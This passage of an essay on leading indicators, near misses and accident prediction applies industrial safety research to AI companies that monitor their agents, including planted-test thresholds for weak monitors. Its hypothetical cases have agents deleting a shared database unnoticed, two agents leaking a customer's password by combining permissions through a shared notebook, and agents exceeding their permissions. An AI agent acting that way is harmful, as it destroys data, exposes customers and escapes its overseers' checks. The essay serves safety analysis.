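Raising the threshold for the weekly test reduces false alarms but makes the test less likely to catch a weak monitor. If a single miss among the 60 planted cases were enough to restrict the agents, a monitor that misses 1 percent of harmful actions would trigger the rule in about 45 percent of weeks, and managers would soon want to drop it. With a threshold of two misses, that monitor would trigger the rule in about 12 percent of weeks, compared with 81 percent for a monitor that misses 5 percent of harmful actions and 99 percent for one that misses 10 percent. These figures treat the 60 cases as independent.

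The last assumption is the easiest to neglect, because each safeguard may pass its own test. The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon's well had redundant means of controlling a blowout, but Leveson points out that they had a common failure mode. The planted tests are also limited to the harmful actions that someone at the company thought of.

### Why near misses reassure people

Suppose one of the company's agents starts to delete a shared database and the monitor misses it, but an engineer who happens to have the database open stops the agent before anything is lost. The managers could conclude that the monitor is unreliable, or that the company's defences worked.

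Experiments suggest that many people would treat a near miss as a success. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one. Their ratings of the manager who failed differed significantly, although luck had made the difference between the failure and the near miss.

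Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect people's own choices. Participants ran a simulated mission with a rover whose wheels might be damaged. According to the study's supplement, two groups saw the same failure data, and one also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

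A near miss justifies only slightly more confidence. If one in ten such episodes has ended in disaster, one more near miss lowers the rate to one in eleven. In the database episode, the monitor also failed, which is a reason to think the next episode will be more dangerous. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) attributes overconfidence after near misses to neglect of the base rate, as people give too much weight to the details of the case in front of them.

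Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found a similar effect for storms in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. Members of the public bought less insurance if they had been through a near miss, and so did specialists in risk and disasters, according to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, so expertise may not help much. Some participants bought none. The effect is not universal. In an experiment by Heinrich, Seifert and Then, near-losses changed how people behaved in an insurance market but not how they valued the insurance individually.

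One reply is that these experiments show a fault in how people interpret near misses, which a company can partly correct. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people take more precautions when they see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and fewer when they see it as one that did not happen. The difference held in several settings, including deep-water oil drilling. An incident form at the AI company could therefore ask what would have happened if the engineer had been at lunch.

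A company can also decide how it will respond to a near miss before one happens, so that relief at the outcome doesn't influence the decision. CCPS advises basing the level of investigation on what could have happened as well as what did, so the AI company might investigate the database episode as thoroughly as if it had lost the data. But managers can waive a rule, as NASA did with its launch constraint, so the number of waivers is also worth tracking as an indicator.

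Peter Madsen, a business professor who studied near misses at NASA, found that people recognised more of them when leaders stressed the project's importance and emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, according to Design World. Near-miss records therefore depend partly on how an organisation behaves, and a careless company may have very few near misses on file because its staff saw them as successes.

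### When a rising count is good news

Near-miss counts are hard to interpret. CCPS reports that when companies start a near-miss programme, an increase in reports is at first a good sign, because staff have become more alert. Serious events may well fall while reported near misses rise. But CCPS also treats a large or growing number of near misses as a possible precursor of something worse, so a manager could reasonably take a doubled count as either a good or a bad sign.

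Indicators that do not depend on voluntary reports largely avoid this difficulty. If the monitor missed one of 60 planted cases last week and four of 60 this week, a more open culture cannot explain the change, because the number of tests was the same and staff recorded every result. Test failures are therefore better for tracking trends, while voluntary reports are more useful for finding problems nobody thought to test for.

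Unlike refineries, AI companies can keep complete logs and examine them again. Suppose the monitor caught 40 harmful actions in the first quarter and an improved version caught 70 in the second. The company can run the improved version over the first quarter's logs. If it finds 65 harmful actions there, nearly all of the increase came from better detection. The company also has to allow for how much work the agents did. If they completed 100,000 tasks in the first quarter and 200,000 in the second, detected harmful actions fell from 65 to 35 per 100,000 tasks, even though the reported count rose by three-quarters.

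Rerunning the monitor cannot reveal actions that both versions miss. To estimate how many there are, the company needs people to read a random sample of the work that the monitor passed as harmless. It should not give anyone a bonus for finding nothing.

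## The view that no indicator can be trusted for rare disasters

To use any of these measures, a company has to decide in advance what to watch. Sceptics think nobody can do this reliably for very rare disasters. They argue that the worst accidents come from combinations nobody listed, that decades of research have failed to show that indicators work, that accidents are too rare to test indicators against, and that people manipulate any number that affects their pay or reputation.

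### Combinations that nobody listed

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, which damaged its core. Charles Perrow wrote a position paper on the accident and concluded that some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them. His explanation, known as normal accident theory, is that these technologies have two properties. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not expect and its operators cannot follow. It has tight coupling when a disturbance spreads too fast for anyone to correct it. When a system has both properties, small failures can combine and make the whole system fail. Perrow called this a "normal accident" because it follows from the nature of the system, even if it seldom happens.

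A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible sets of three, so engineers can't study them all. Extra safeguards add more parts and combinations. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, later updated) argues that safeguards may even create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, the test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

An accident may happen without any part failing. Suppose an AI company lets one agent read confidential files but not send messages outside the company, while another agent can send messages but not read the files. Someone then gives both agents a shared notebook. The first agent copies a customer's password into its notes, and the second pastes the notes into an email. Both agents stayed within their permissions, so a count of failed safeguards would not have risen beforehand.

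Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), describes how little the earlier warnings helped. In September 1977 a relief valve failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because pressure was rising in one part of the system, while it was falling in the core. The core was not damaged because the plant was running at only about 9 percent of capacity. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, which built the reactors at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, suggested warning every plant with the same equipment. The proposal moved slowly through the company until a manager remarked in passing that there was no problem. Nineteen months after the engineer's first memo, the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake. An engineer at another utility had also described the sequence in a report that reached the nuclear regulator in November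 1977 and Babcock and Wilcox in April 1978.

The presidential inquiry saw this as a failure of communication, but Perrow thought the manager had simply given the matter a low priority, as anyone might have done at the time. American nuclear plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, or over 3,000 in those nineteen months. The Davis-Besse memo and the O-ring memos stand out today because of hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it.

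This history counts against part of Perrow's argument, because two engineers had described the combination before the accident. Three Mile Island is better evidence that organisations have too many warnings than that they have none. A company can sort its warnings without knowing which accident is coming. For example, it could require a senior manager to answer every report that staff had cut back a last line of defence, which would have included the report on Davis-Besse. Whether this rule is practical depends on how many other reports it would have covered, and Perrow does not give that number.

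The best reply to Perrow is that few disasters fit his theory of normal accidents, which covers only accidents that happen even though everyone tried hard to be safe. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) accepts that Chernobyl, Fukushima, Bhopal and BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico do not meet this condition. It attributes them to management failures, with complexity and coupling as contributing factors. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) argues that bad management easily explains even Perrow's main example. If Hopkins is right, an observer could usually have seen signs of bad management beforehand, though the people who diagnosed it already knew that an accident had happened.

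A company can also measure complexity and coupling directly, without listing the accidents they might cause. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticise Perrow for assigning these properties to whole industries in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous group, yet airliners seldom crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He put manufacturing in the safest group, although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred how tightly coupled a system was from how often it failed, which would make the theory circular.

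Leveson and colleagues treat both properties as choices that engineers make. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. An AI company could count how many agents share each workspace and measure how long staff have to stop an action before it becomes irreversible. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) offers some support for this approach. In 70 American refineries, accidental releases were related to the availability of resources, which Wolf links to coupling. An association within one five-year period is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, but it suggests that Perrow's theory can supply useful indicators even though it also gives reasons to distrust them.

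Perrow's remedy was for designers to build systems from separate modules, so that a failure in one would not spread, and for society to abandon potentially catastrophic systems that designers could not divide this way. This is a serious alternative to prediction, but someone still has to judge which systems are too complex and too tightly coupled, and that judgement relies on observable features of a system that has not yet failed.

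### What the research reviews found

Sceptics can also point to the limited results of research on safety indicators. *Process safety indicators, a review of literature* (Swuste, Theunissen and colleagues, 2016) compares primary research with the secondary literature. The secondary literature divides indicators into leading and lagging, but researchers in the primary literature question both this division and whether putting numbers on safety is useful. The review found no "silver bullet", and it found an ambiguous relationship between indicators of management and the latent errors that investigators keep finding after major accidents. This weakens the case for predicting accidents from how a company is run.

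In a 2019 review of scientific and professional publications, drawing largely on their group's earlier reviews, Swuste and colleagues examined which indicators follow from the main theories of major accidents and how solid those indicators are. The theories dated from the late 1970s to the late 1990s and included those of Turner, Reason and Perrow. If a leading indicator measures an early stage of an accident and a lagging indicator measures a later stage of the same accident, changes in the first should be followed by changes in the second. Swuste and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated such a link, and they judged most published indicators not solid enough. Most of the theories explain past accidents and offer only a few starting points for indicators, such as Groeneweg's basic risk factors and Perrow's two properties.

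The 2019 review mainly found a shortage of research. It does not estimate how well any particular indicator predicts accidents, so it can't show that they all predict badly. There would be good reason to give up on indicators if researchers had tested fifty and all had failed. Because there is so little research, the burden of proof is on a company that claims its indicators work.

Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, thinks that part of the problem is the classification itself. In a good classification, the members of each type resemble one another and differ clearly from the members of other types. Mazri finds three incompatible ideas of what "leading" means:

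- For a given safeguard, a leading indicator comes from routine checks and a lagging one from an accident or other adverse event.
- A leading indicator measures something before the central event of the bow-tie diagram, such as a leak, and a lagging one measures something after it.
- A leading indicator tracks any change in the organisation that could raise or lower the risk.

Safety experts borrowed the terms "leading" and "lagging" from economics, where a turning point is a change of direction in a series of numbers. They have no agreed equivalent of a turning point, so the same number can be leading for one department and lagging for another. If an AI company's monitor misses more planted actions this month, the monitoring team may treat this as a lagging measure of its own work, while the manager who approves releases may treat it as a leading measure of harm. *Constructs of leading indicators*,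 a review of 93 publications, found the definitions mostly ambiguous and inconsistent.

Mazri also criticises the pyramid behind the American Petroleum Institute's four tiers. The pyramid derives from H. W. Heinrich's research on everyday workplace accidents, which looked for a statistical relationship between near misses or dangerous behaviour and major injuries. Nobody has shown that such a relationship holds for explosions and toxic releases. A refinery that reduces its lowest-tier events therefore can't assume that an explosion has become proportionately less likely.

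Researchers can still compare overdue inspections with later fires, whatever the two counts are called. Mazri suggests judging each effort by a more immediate result. For example, a company that trains workers to recognise incidents would check whether they report more of them. A single safeguard is also easier to test than a whole plant, but Mazri acknowledges that testing safeguards separately leaves out how they interact, which was Perrow's main worry.

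### Base rates and the wait for accidents

Even a good warning sign usually gives a false alarm when disasters are rare. Suppose that 2 percent of companies have a serious accident in a given year, and that some warning sign, such as a safety team with no power to delay a release, is present in 90 percent of those companies and 40 percent of the rest. Among 1,000 companies, the numbers would be:

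| | Accident that year | No accident | Total | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 18 | 392 | 410 | 4.4 percent |
| Sign absent | 2 | 588 | 590 | 0.3 percent |

A company with the sign has only a 4.4 percent chance of an accident. People may expect a much higher figure if they remember that 90 percent of the companies with accidents had the sign. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen noticed in 1955 that other psychologists tended to confuse these two probabilities when making diagnoses. Accident inquiries can lead to the same mistake because they examine only failures.

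Before anyone looks for the sign, the odds of an accident are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The sign is 90/40 = 2.25 times as common in companies that will have an accident as in those that won't, so it raises the odds to 2.25 to 49, which is a 4.4 percent chance. To raise the chance to 50 percent, a sign would have to be 49 times as common in companies that will have one. Three independent signs, each as strong as the first, would together raise it to about 19 percent, but signs of carelessness tend to occur together, so the true figure would probably be lower.

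A weak sign can still be worth acting on. In this example, companies with the sign are about 13 times as likely to have an accident as those without it. Suppose an inspection costs $1 million and halves a company's chance of an accident, and each accident costs $200 million. Inspecting the 410 companies with the sign would cost $410 million and prevent nine accidents, saving $1.8 billion. Inspecting the other 590 would cost $590 million and prevent one, saving $200 million. A regulator could therefore use the sign to decide where to send inspectors, but not to announce that a particular company is about to have a disaster.

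The sceptics' better objection is that nobody knows the real values of the 90 percent and 40 percent figures. An analyst has to estimate them from accidents, and a small industry has very few. If ten companies average one accident per 50 company-years, the group will average one accident every five years, with a 36 percent chance of none in a given five-year period.

One accident would be weak evidence that a warning sign works. If the sign were useless and present in 40 percent of all companies, the first company to have an accident would still have a 40 percent chance of showing it. Six independent accidents would make a reasonable test. The useless sign would appear in at least five of the six companies only about 4 percent of the time, while a sign present in 90 percent of failing companies would do so 89 percent of the time. If each plant or company had the same accident rate, an industry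 with 300 plants would have six accidents in about a year, but ten AI companies would take about 30 years.

A regulator that insists on validating an indicator against AI disasters would have to wait for several to happen. By then the indicator might no longer mean the same thing, because companies would have replaced their models and safeguards many times. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* observes that mature industries built up their safety norms over decades, often suffering accidents in the process.

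### Testing indicators on milder outcomes

The obvious reply is to test indicators against more frequent events. Suppose each of the ten companies has six incidents a year in which an agent exceeds its permissions and staff contain it. Researchers would then have 60 events a year instead of one every five years. They could learn within a year or two whether companies with a powerless safety team have more of these incidents.

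The 60 events would still come from only ten companies, which limits what the comparison can show. Chance alone would give the four companies with the sign the four highest incident rates only once in 210 times. But those four might also be the largest or use the riskiest agents. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by comparing teams within one company, or the same team before and after a change.

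Counts of frequent events can also be noisy. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. It attributed 96 to 98 percent of the variation in the recordable injury rate, the measure that misled BP at Texas City, to chance. A company's past rate predicted its future rate only with at least 100 months of data. One injury in 200,000 hours of work is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66. Establishing a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 would take about 300 million hours, a year's work for 150,000 people.

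Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between trends in the injury rate and deaths, and concluded that injuries and deaths occur for different reasons. If they are right, an indicator that predicted injuries perfectly could be useless for predicting deaths. But deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a modest association might not have shown up in records from ten companies.

Milder outcomes are a good substitute for a disaster in testing an indicator only if they share its causes. Even then, an indicator may predict how often trouble starts without predicting whether anyone can stop it. Agents at two AI companies might delete files by mistake equally often, while only one company has backups that the agents cannot reach. A test based on deletions would rate the companies as equally safe. The substitution also fails if careful companies report more of their minor incidents, because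 an indicator that predicts honest reporting would then seem to predict worse safety. Nor can this method be used for a disaster that has no milder version, as may be true of loss of control.

Researchers can partly check whether an indicator that predicts minor incidents also predicts disasters by testing it at several levels of severity. For example, companies with overworked reviewers might have twice as many incidents as other companies, whether the incidents are minor, destroy internal data or harm customers. Researchers could then reasonably expect a similar ratio for worse incidents, though they couldn't be certain of it. If the ratio fell from two to 1.5 and then to one as severity increased, they would have no reason to expect the indicator to predict disasters.

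### Bonuses for low numbers

The remaining argument is that an indicator may work only until people have a reason to manipulate it. Walter Cardin was safety manager for the Shaw Group, a contractor at three nuclear sites of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government agency. The contractor earned bonuses for low injury rates. *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Tennessee, 2013) reports that the evidence at his trial covered more than 80 injuries between 2004 and 2006 that he had not properly recorded, including broken bones and torn ligaments. The company used the false rates to collect over $2.5 million. It later paid back twice that amount, and a judge sentenced Cardin to 78 months in prison.

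The fraud also made the sites more dangerous. Prosecutors said that employees became more reluctant to report injuries and that employers failed to deal with safety problems. Some workers testified that they had received proper medical treatment late or not at all.

In California, the utility Southern California Edison did something similar for longer. The state's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, had introduced performance rewards in 1996, partly to improve employee safety. In its 2008 *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR)*, the commission found that the company had submitted false and misleading health and safety data, which determined its rewards for seven years. Managers at its San Onofre nuclear plant recorded work injuries as having happened at home and pressed doctors to use adhesive strips instead of stitches, according to the Los Angeles Times'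 *Edison argues for lower fine*. The $35 million penalty for the safety data consisted of $20 million in refunds and $15 million in forgone rewards.

Manipulation weakens a warning sign most when the companies most likely to have an accident are also the most likely to hide the sign. Suppose that, among the companies with the sign in the earlier example, half of those that will have an accident hide it, as do a quarter of the rest. The sign would then be visible in nine of the 20 companies that will have an accident and 294 of the 980 that will not. A company with a visible sign would have a 3.0 percent chance of an accident, compared with 1.6 percent for a company without one. The ratio between these risks would be less than two, down from 13 when no company hid the sign.

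Both frauds involved lagging indicators, so they are no reason to prefer accident counts to leading indicators. They do suggest that companies should not tie bonuses to numbers that the recipients can alter. A separate record also helps. The case against Cardin relied on medical records and injured employees, who contradicted his account. For an AI company, the equivalent would be computing logs that the safety team cannot edit.

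Such checks can take years of work. The TVA investigation took six years, and its investigators reviewed over 500,000 documents. Reputation is also harder than pay to separate from an indicator, because a company that looks bad on a published indicator has a reason to improve the number even if no one's bonus depends on it. A regulator could reduce this incentive by collecting some indicators privately, though outsiders would then have to trust the regulator.

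### What would change a sceptic's mind

A sceptic worried about missing evidence should accept a forecast that nobody could revise afterwards, in which researchers publish their scores for several dozen companies in advance, together with a definition of an accident. The scores would have to predict accidents better than the base rate, and better than a simple measure such as the number of agents each company runs, because a company that does more will usually have more accidents. Success with a second group of companies would be even more convincing, since an indicator can fit the first group by luck.

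A different experiment would deal with hindsight bias. Researchers could collect internal records from 20 pairs of similar organisations, one of which later had a disaster. They would remove the names and everything written after a date well before the disaster, then ask experts to pick the organisation in each pair that failed. An expert who guessed would get at least 15 right only about 2 percent of the time. The researchers would have to avoid famous cases such as the Challenger disaster, which any safety expert would recognise from a mention of the O-rings.

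Perrow's argument would be much weaker if most serious accidents turned out to follow paths that the company had already listed. The listed paths would have to be specific, since an entry like "an agent causes harm" covers almost any accident. If nine accidents in ten had followed a listed path, it would be sensible to watch the safeguards on those paths. If only one in ten had, the sceptics would be largely right, and companies would do better to follow Perrow's advice and simplify their systems.

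A sceptic worried about manipulation could ask for an example of an indicator that kept predicting well for several years after people's pay or reputation came to depend on it.

Some sceptics may not accept any of this evidence. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no accident-free record can exclude a future normal accident. But this would still hold if an indicator warned of nine accidents out of ten, so it gives a regulator no reason to do without indicators.

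## Whether measured practices have predicted later failures

Several research groups have measured a practice or a precursor and then counted the failures that followed. But most used existing records instead of publishing a forecast in advance, so they could have tried several analyses and reported the most striking one.

Many of the results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in failures that the indicator accounts for, so an indicator with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9 percent.

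### Near misses and deaths in American mines

The largest test uses the reports that American mines must send to their federal regulator. These cover deaths, injuries and certain dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as roof falls, unplanned explosions and failures of hoisting equipment. *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) used reports from 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017 to test whether one year's injuries and near misses predicted deaths in the next. It counted each year in which a mine had at least one death as one fatal event, and found 413.

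Their model was:

ln(odds of a fatal event this year) = a + b × (incidents last year) + c × ln(hours worked this year)

Yorio and colleagues fitted the model separately for each kind of incident. It includes hours worked because mines with more employees have more people at risk of a fatal accident. Each additional near miss was associated with 3 percent higher odds of a fatal event the next year, where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. The increase was 4 percent for each injury that cost no working time and 2 percent for each injury that led to lost or restricted days. Injuries that caused permanent disability did not significantly predict fatal events.

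These effects multiply, so ten more near misses would be associated with about 34 percent higher odds of a fatal event (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). If one mine has a 1 in 500 chance of a fatal event, a similar mine with ten more near misses would have about a 1 in 370 chance. A regulator could use this to decide which mines to inspect first, but almost every mine with ten extra near misses would still have no deaths that year.

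Some of the association may reflect the type of mine rather than how well people run it, because the model adjusts for hours worked but not for mine type. Nearly half of the sites were sand and gravel operations, and 18 percent were coal mines. Coal mines can have explosive gas and roof falls, hazards that gravel pits usually don't have. Near-miss counts may partly be distinguishing dangerous types of mine from safer ones, which a regulator can do without counting near misses.

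The closest thing to a replication is an earlier study by Yorio and Moore, which covered an overlapping set of mines from 2000 to 2012. It also found that near misses predicted deaths. But it found that disabling injuries predicted deaths and milder ones did not, the reverse of what the later study found. Near misses are therefore the only measure with consistent support, though the two studies share some of their data.

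Yorio and colleagues also found that a mine's reported near misses were 67 percent higher in the year after a fatal event, while its injuries did not change significantly. They suggest that miners become much more likely to report near misses after a death.

Only 21 of the 413 fatal events killed more than one person. The study counts the 2010 Upper Big Branch disaster, which killed 29 miners, the same as an accident that killed one. It is good evidence about ordinary fatal accidents but very weak evidence about mine disasters.

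Researchers in other industries have found the opposite relationship. In commercial aviation, more reported incidents were associated with fewer deaths. Mendeloff and Burns found that American states with low rates of nonfatal injury tended to have higher death rates. One explanation is that low counts often reflect underreporting. Mines may differ because the law lists the events they must report, and a collapsed roof is hard to hide. Another explanation is that the minor events and the deaths had different causes. Bellamy, who analysed 23,000 serious incidents in 2015, concluded that minor incidents are informative about severe ones only within the same category of hazard.

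### Safety climate and leaks offshore

Oil and gas leaks on offshore platforms meet Bellamy's condition better than most injuries do, since a leak that ignites can destroy the platform. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (Kongsvik, Johnsen and Sklet, 2011) compared survey answers from 2,188 workers at one company with leak records for 28 installations. Installations with worse safety climate scores had more leaks over the next 12 months. The scores also explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did.

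However, the scores also correlated with leaks in the 12 months before the survey. Workers who have just seen several leaks have good reason to rate safety poorly. If an installation leaks every year because its pipes are old, past leaks will lower its scores and more leaks will follow, even if the workers' attitudes make no difference. To show that the survey adds anything, researchers would have to check whether survey scores and past leaks together predict future leaks better than past leaks alone.

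Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors (hydrocarbon leaks)*, found significant correlations between leaks and safety climate across the Norwegian offshore industry. Previous attempts to relate the industry's various safety data had been inconclusive. Their study was the most extensive until then, and it may have found correlations because it had more data. But repeated attempts also make it more likely that one of them will find a correlation by chance.

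In *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016) tested whether surveys could single out an offshore platform that was about to have a disaster. They examined survey results from before three major close calls in the Norwegian offshore industry. Only one of the three installations had scored worse than the industry average a year earlier. Scores changed so little over time that the researchers doubted any manager would have acted on the changes.

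Three cases are too few to be conclusive, but the result is compatible with the leak studies. A correlation across 28 installations means that installations with poor scores leak more on average. Many of them may still avoid a serious accident, and some with good scores may have one.

### How soon a survey goes out of date

The offshore studies counted leaks over a year. In *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, Bergman, Payne and colleagues asked whether that is too long. In 2007 they surveyed workers at a multinational chemical company and linked 7,467 responses from 42 sites in 12 countries to more than 14,000 incident records from the two years before and the two years after the survey. Workers rated eight statements, including one that site management was strict about safety when work fell behind schedule.

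The researchers controlled for other differences between sites, including how hazardous their chemical processes were, and calculated how much of the remaining variation in incidents the survey explained. They repeated this for incidents counted over 1 month, 2 months, and so on up to 24. "More serious" incidents are injuries beyond first aid, such as broken bones, or damage of $10,000 to $150,000. Minor incidents are cuts and bruises or less costly damage.

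| Months counted after the survey | Variation explained, more serious incidents | Variation explained, minor incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 2 | 4.6 percent | 5.2 percent |
| 3 | 5.3 percent | 4.3 percent |
| 4 | 1.9 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 5 | 1.0 percent | 3.9 percent |
| 12 | 0.4 percent | 5.8 percent |
| 24 | 0.9 percent | 5.4 percent |

Bergman concluded that a survey has "basically no predictive power" from four months out, according to Safety+Health's *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says*. An earlier meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues similarly found that the link between safety climate and later injuries was weaker over longer periods.

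The evidence that the survey stops predicting incidents after three months is weaker than it looks. Bergman and colleagues interpreted any result that explained more than 1 percent of the variation. By a rough calculation, a questionnaire that measured nothing would explain about 2 percent by chance, because the model had only 42 sites and several other variables. Only the 10.8 percent in the first month is clearly more than chance would produce. The results for minor incidents also fit poorly with a three-month limit, since the survey explained about as much over two years as over two months. It did not predict near misses at all.

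A site's past record predicted later incidents much better than the survey did. The more serious incidents in the year before the survey had a correlation of 0.71 with those in the year after, whereas the survey's correlation with them was 0.08, in the wrong direction. Part of the 0.71 probably reflects size, because a large site has more incidents every year. Still, a company trying to predict which sites would have injuries the next year would have learned more from its old incident reports than from surveying its workers.

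The worst category, which covers deaths, permanent disability and damage above $150,000, had too few incidents in four years for the researchers to analyse.

### Emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants

In the summer of 2010, 2,876 workers at 63 of the 65 American nuclear power sites answered most of a 110-question survey about safety. After collecting the answers, the researchers dropped 50 of the questions and compared each site's average on the other 60 with its performance in that year and the next. They called what they measured safety culture, though strictly speaking a questionnaire measures safety climate. Negative correlations in the table mean that sites with better scores had fewer problems. With 63 sites, a correlation has to be about 0.25 or larger, in either direction, to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

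| Outcome | Correlation with the survey, 2010 | Correlation with the survey, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns of the reactor | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Workplace accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

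Only the 2011 column tests whether the survey predicted later problems, because some of the 2010 problems came before the survey and could have influenced the answers. The survey did fairly well. It predicted several kinds of trouble a year ahead, all in the expected direction, though it accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in emergency shutdowns. It also predicted further ahead than Bergman's results from chemical sites would suggest.

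The results for individual parts of the survey are less stable. In 2010, workers' opinion of their training was the part most closely related to shutdowns, with a correlation of −0.46. In 2011 that correlation was −0.09. The researchers checked nine parts of the survey and an overall score against 11 outcomes in two years, or 220 correlations, so some large ones would have turned up by luck. A plant that spent its safety budget on training because of the 2010 result would have relied on a correlation that had almost disappeared a year later.

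None of these outcomes is a nuclear accident. An emergency shutdown is often a safeguard responding properly to something unexpected, so the number of shutdowns shows how often trouble starts but not whether the plant could contain it.

### Briefings and physical controls on construction sites

Lingard, Hallowell and colleagues (2017) followed one large infrastructure project for five years. According to Yorio and colleagues, the number of safety talks, observations of workers' behaviour and audit results all predicted later injury rates, and injury rates also predicted later changes in the number of talks and audits.

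Prediction in both directions is to be expected when managers respond to events. For example, if injuries rise in March, managers might double the safety talks in April, and injuries might fall in May. The talks would then look protective when compared with injuries a month later, but like a symptom of trouble when compared with injuries a month earlier. An analyst who doesn't choose the interval in advance could find support for either view. The data also come from a single project, so they cannot show whether projects with more talks are safer.

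*Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, published by Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues in June 2026, reports a more direct test using field data from 31 utility and construction companies. Over three months in 2024, trained assessors visited work sites and scored pre-job briefings against 15 items, such as whether the crew discussed a control for each hazard. They also measured the share of high-energy hazards, such as a suspended load or a fall from more than four feet, that had a "direct control". A direct control is a safeguard, such as a guard rail or a fall-arrest harness, that targets the hazard itself and still works if someone makes an unrelated mistake. On average, only about half of the hazards had one.

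The researchers then counted injuries over the next four months. For each additional percentage point of hazards that had a direct control, a company had about 3 percent fewer serious injuries and deaths per hour worked. By their model, a company with 1,000 full-time workers would average about 2.5 serious injuries a year if it had direct controls for none of these hazards and 0.5 if it had them for half.

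Companies with better briefings had a higher number of serious injuries, about 7 percent more for each point on the briefing score. Taken literally, this means that a company that raised its score by ten points would have about twice as many. The researchers suggest that companies with formal briefings may also report serious injuries more honestly. This is plausible, but the same explanation could apply to any result in the study, and it is suspicious that the researchers use it only for the unwelcome one.

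More likely, the data are too sparse to support either estimate firmly. The companies had 106 serious injuries and deaths in 22 months of records, which would be about 19 in the four relevant months if spread evenly. Only 23 companies had usable scores for controls and 19 for briefings. Utilities also scored about 22 points higher than contractors on average, and the injury model adjusts for hours worked but not for company type. If contractors do more dangerous work, they would have more injuries even with identical controls.

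The finding about controls nevertheless fits Hopkins's advice to measure how well controls work and to be wary of counting safety activity. The study would be worth repeating with a few hundred companies.

The strongest correlation in this group comes from *Predictive Validity of Safety Leading Indicators* (2016), which covered 261 contractors on oil and gas construction projects. The correlation between the model's predictions and actual outcomes was 0.73 for injury rates and 0.53 for injury severity. The model also fitted data from contractors whose data was not used to build it, a check that few of the other studies included.

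Matthew Hallowell worked on both that study and the later one that attributed at least 96 percent of the variation in ten construction companies' injury rates to chance. If only 4 percent of the variation were real, even a perfect indicator's correlation with the injury rate could not exceed 0.2. Both results can be right only if the 261 contractors differed from one another far more than the ten companies' monthly figures did. In any case, the outcome being predicted is the recordable injury rate, which misled BP at Texas City.

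### Failures and break-ins in software

Software companies have an advantage over refineries as subjects for this research, because software has thousands of parts and many of them fail. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), by Nachiappan Nagappan, Brendan Murphy and Victor Basili, tested whether facts about the people who worked on each program file in Microsoft's Windows Vista identified the files that failed after release. These facts included how many engineers had worked on the file, how many of them had left the company, and how widely the work was spread across the management hierarchy.

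About 86 percent of the files the model flagged turned out to be failure-prone, and it flagged about 84 percent of all the failure-prone files. It predicted failures better than models based on code complexity, the amount of code changed, test coverage, or the number of bugs engineers found before release.

This is the best statistical support for the idea that organisation predicts failure, but it supports a narrower theory than Turner's or Vaughan's. The researchers measured how many people shared responsibility for a piece of work, not how managers treated bad news. They also studied only one product at one company, and the failures were ordinary bugs rather than disasters.

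*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu et al., 2015) forecast break-ins at organisations from 258 measurements that anyone could make over the internet. Some were signs of careless management, such as badly configured servers, and others were signs of existing infection, such as spam coming from an organisation's network. Liu and colleagues trained and tested a model on more than 1,000 reported security incidents from 2013 and 2014. It flagged 90 percent of the organisations that suffered an incident and 10 percent of those that did not.

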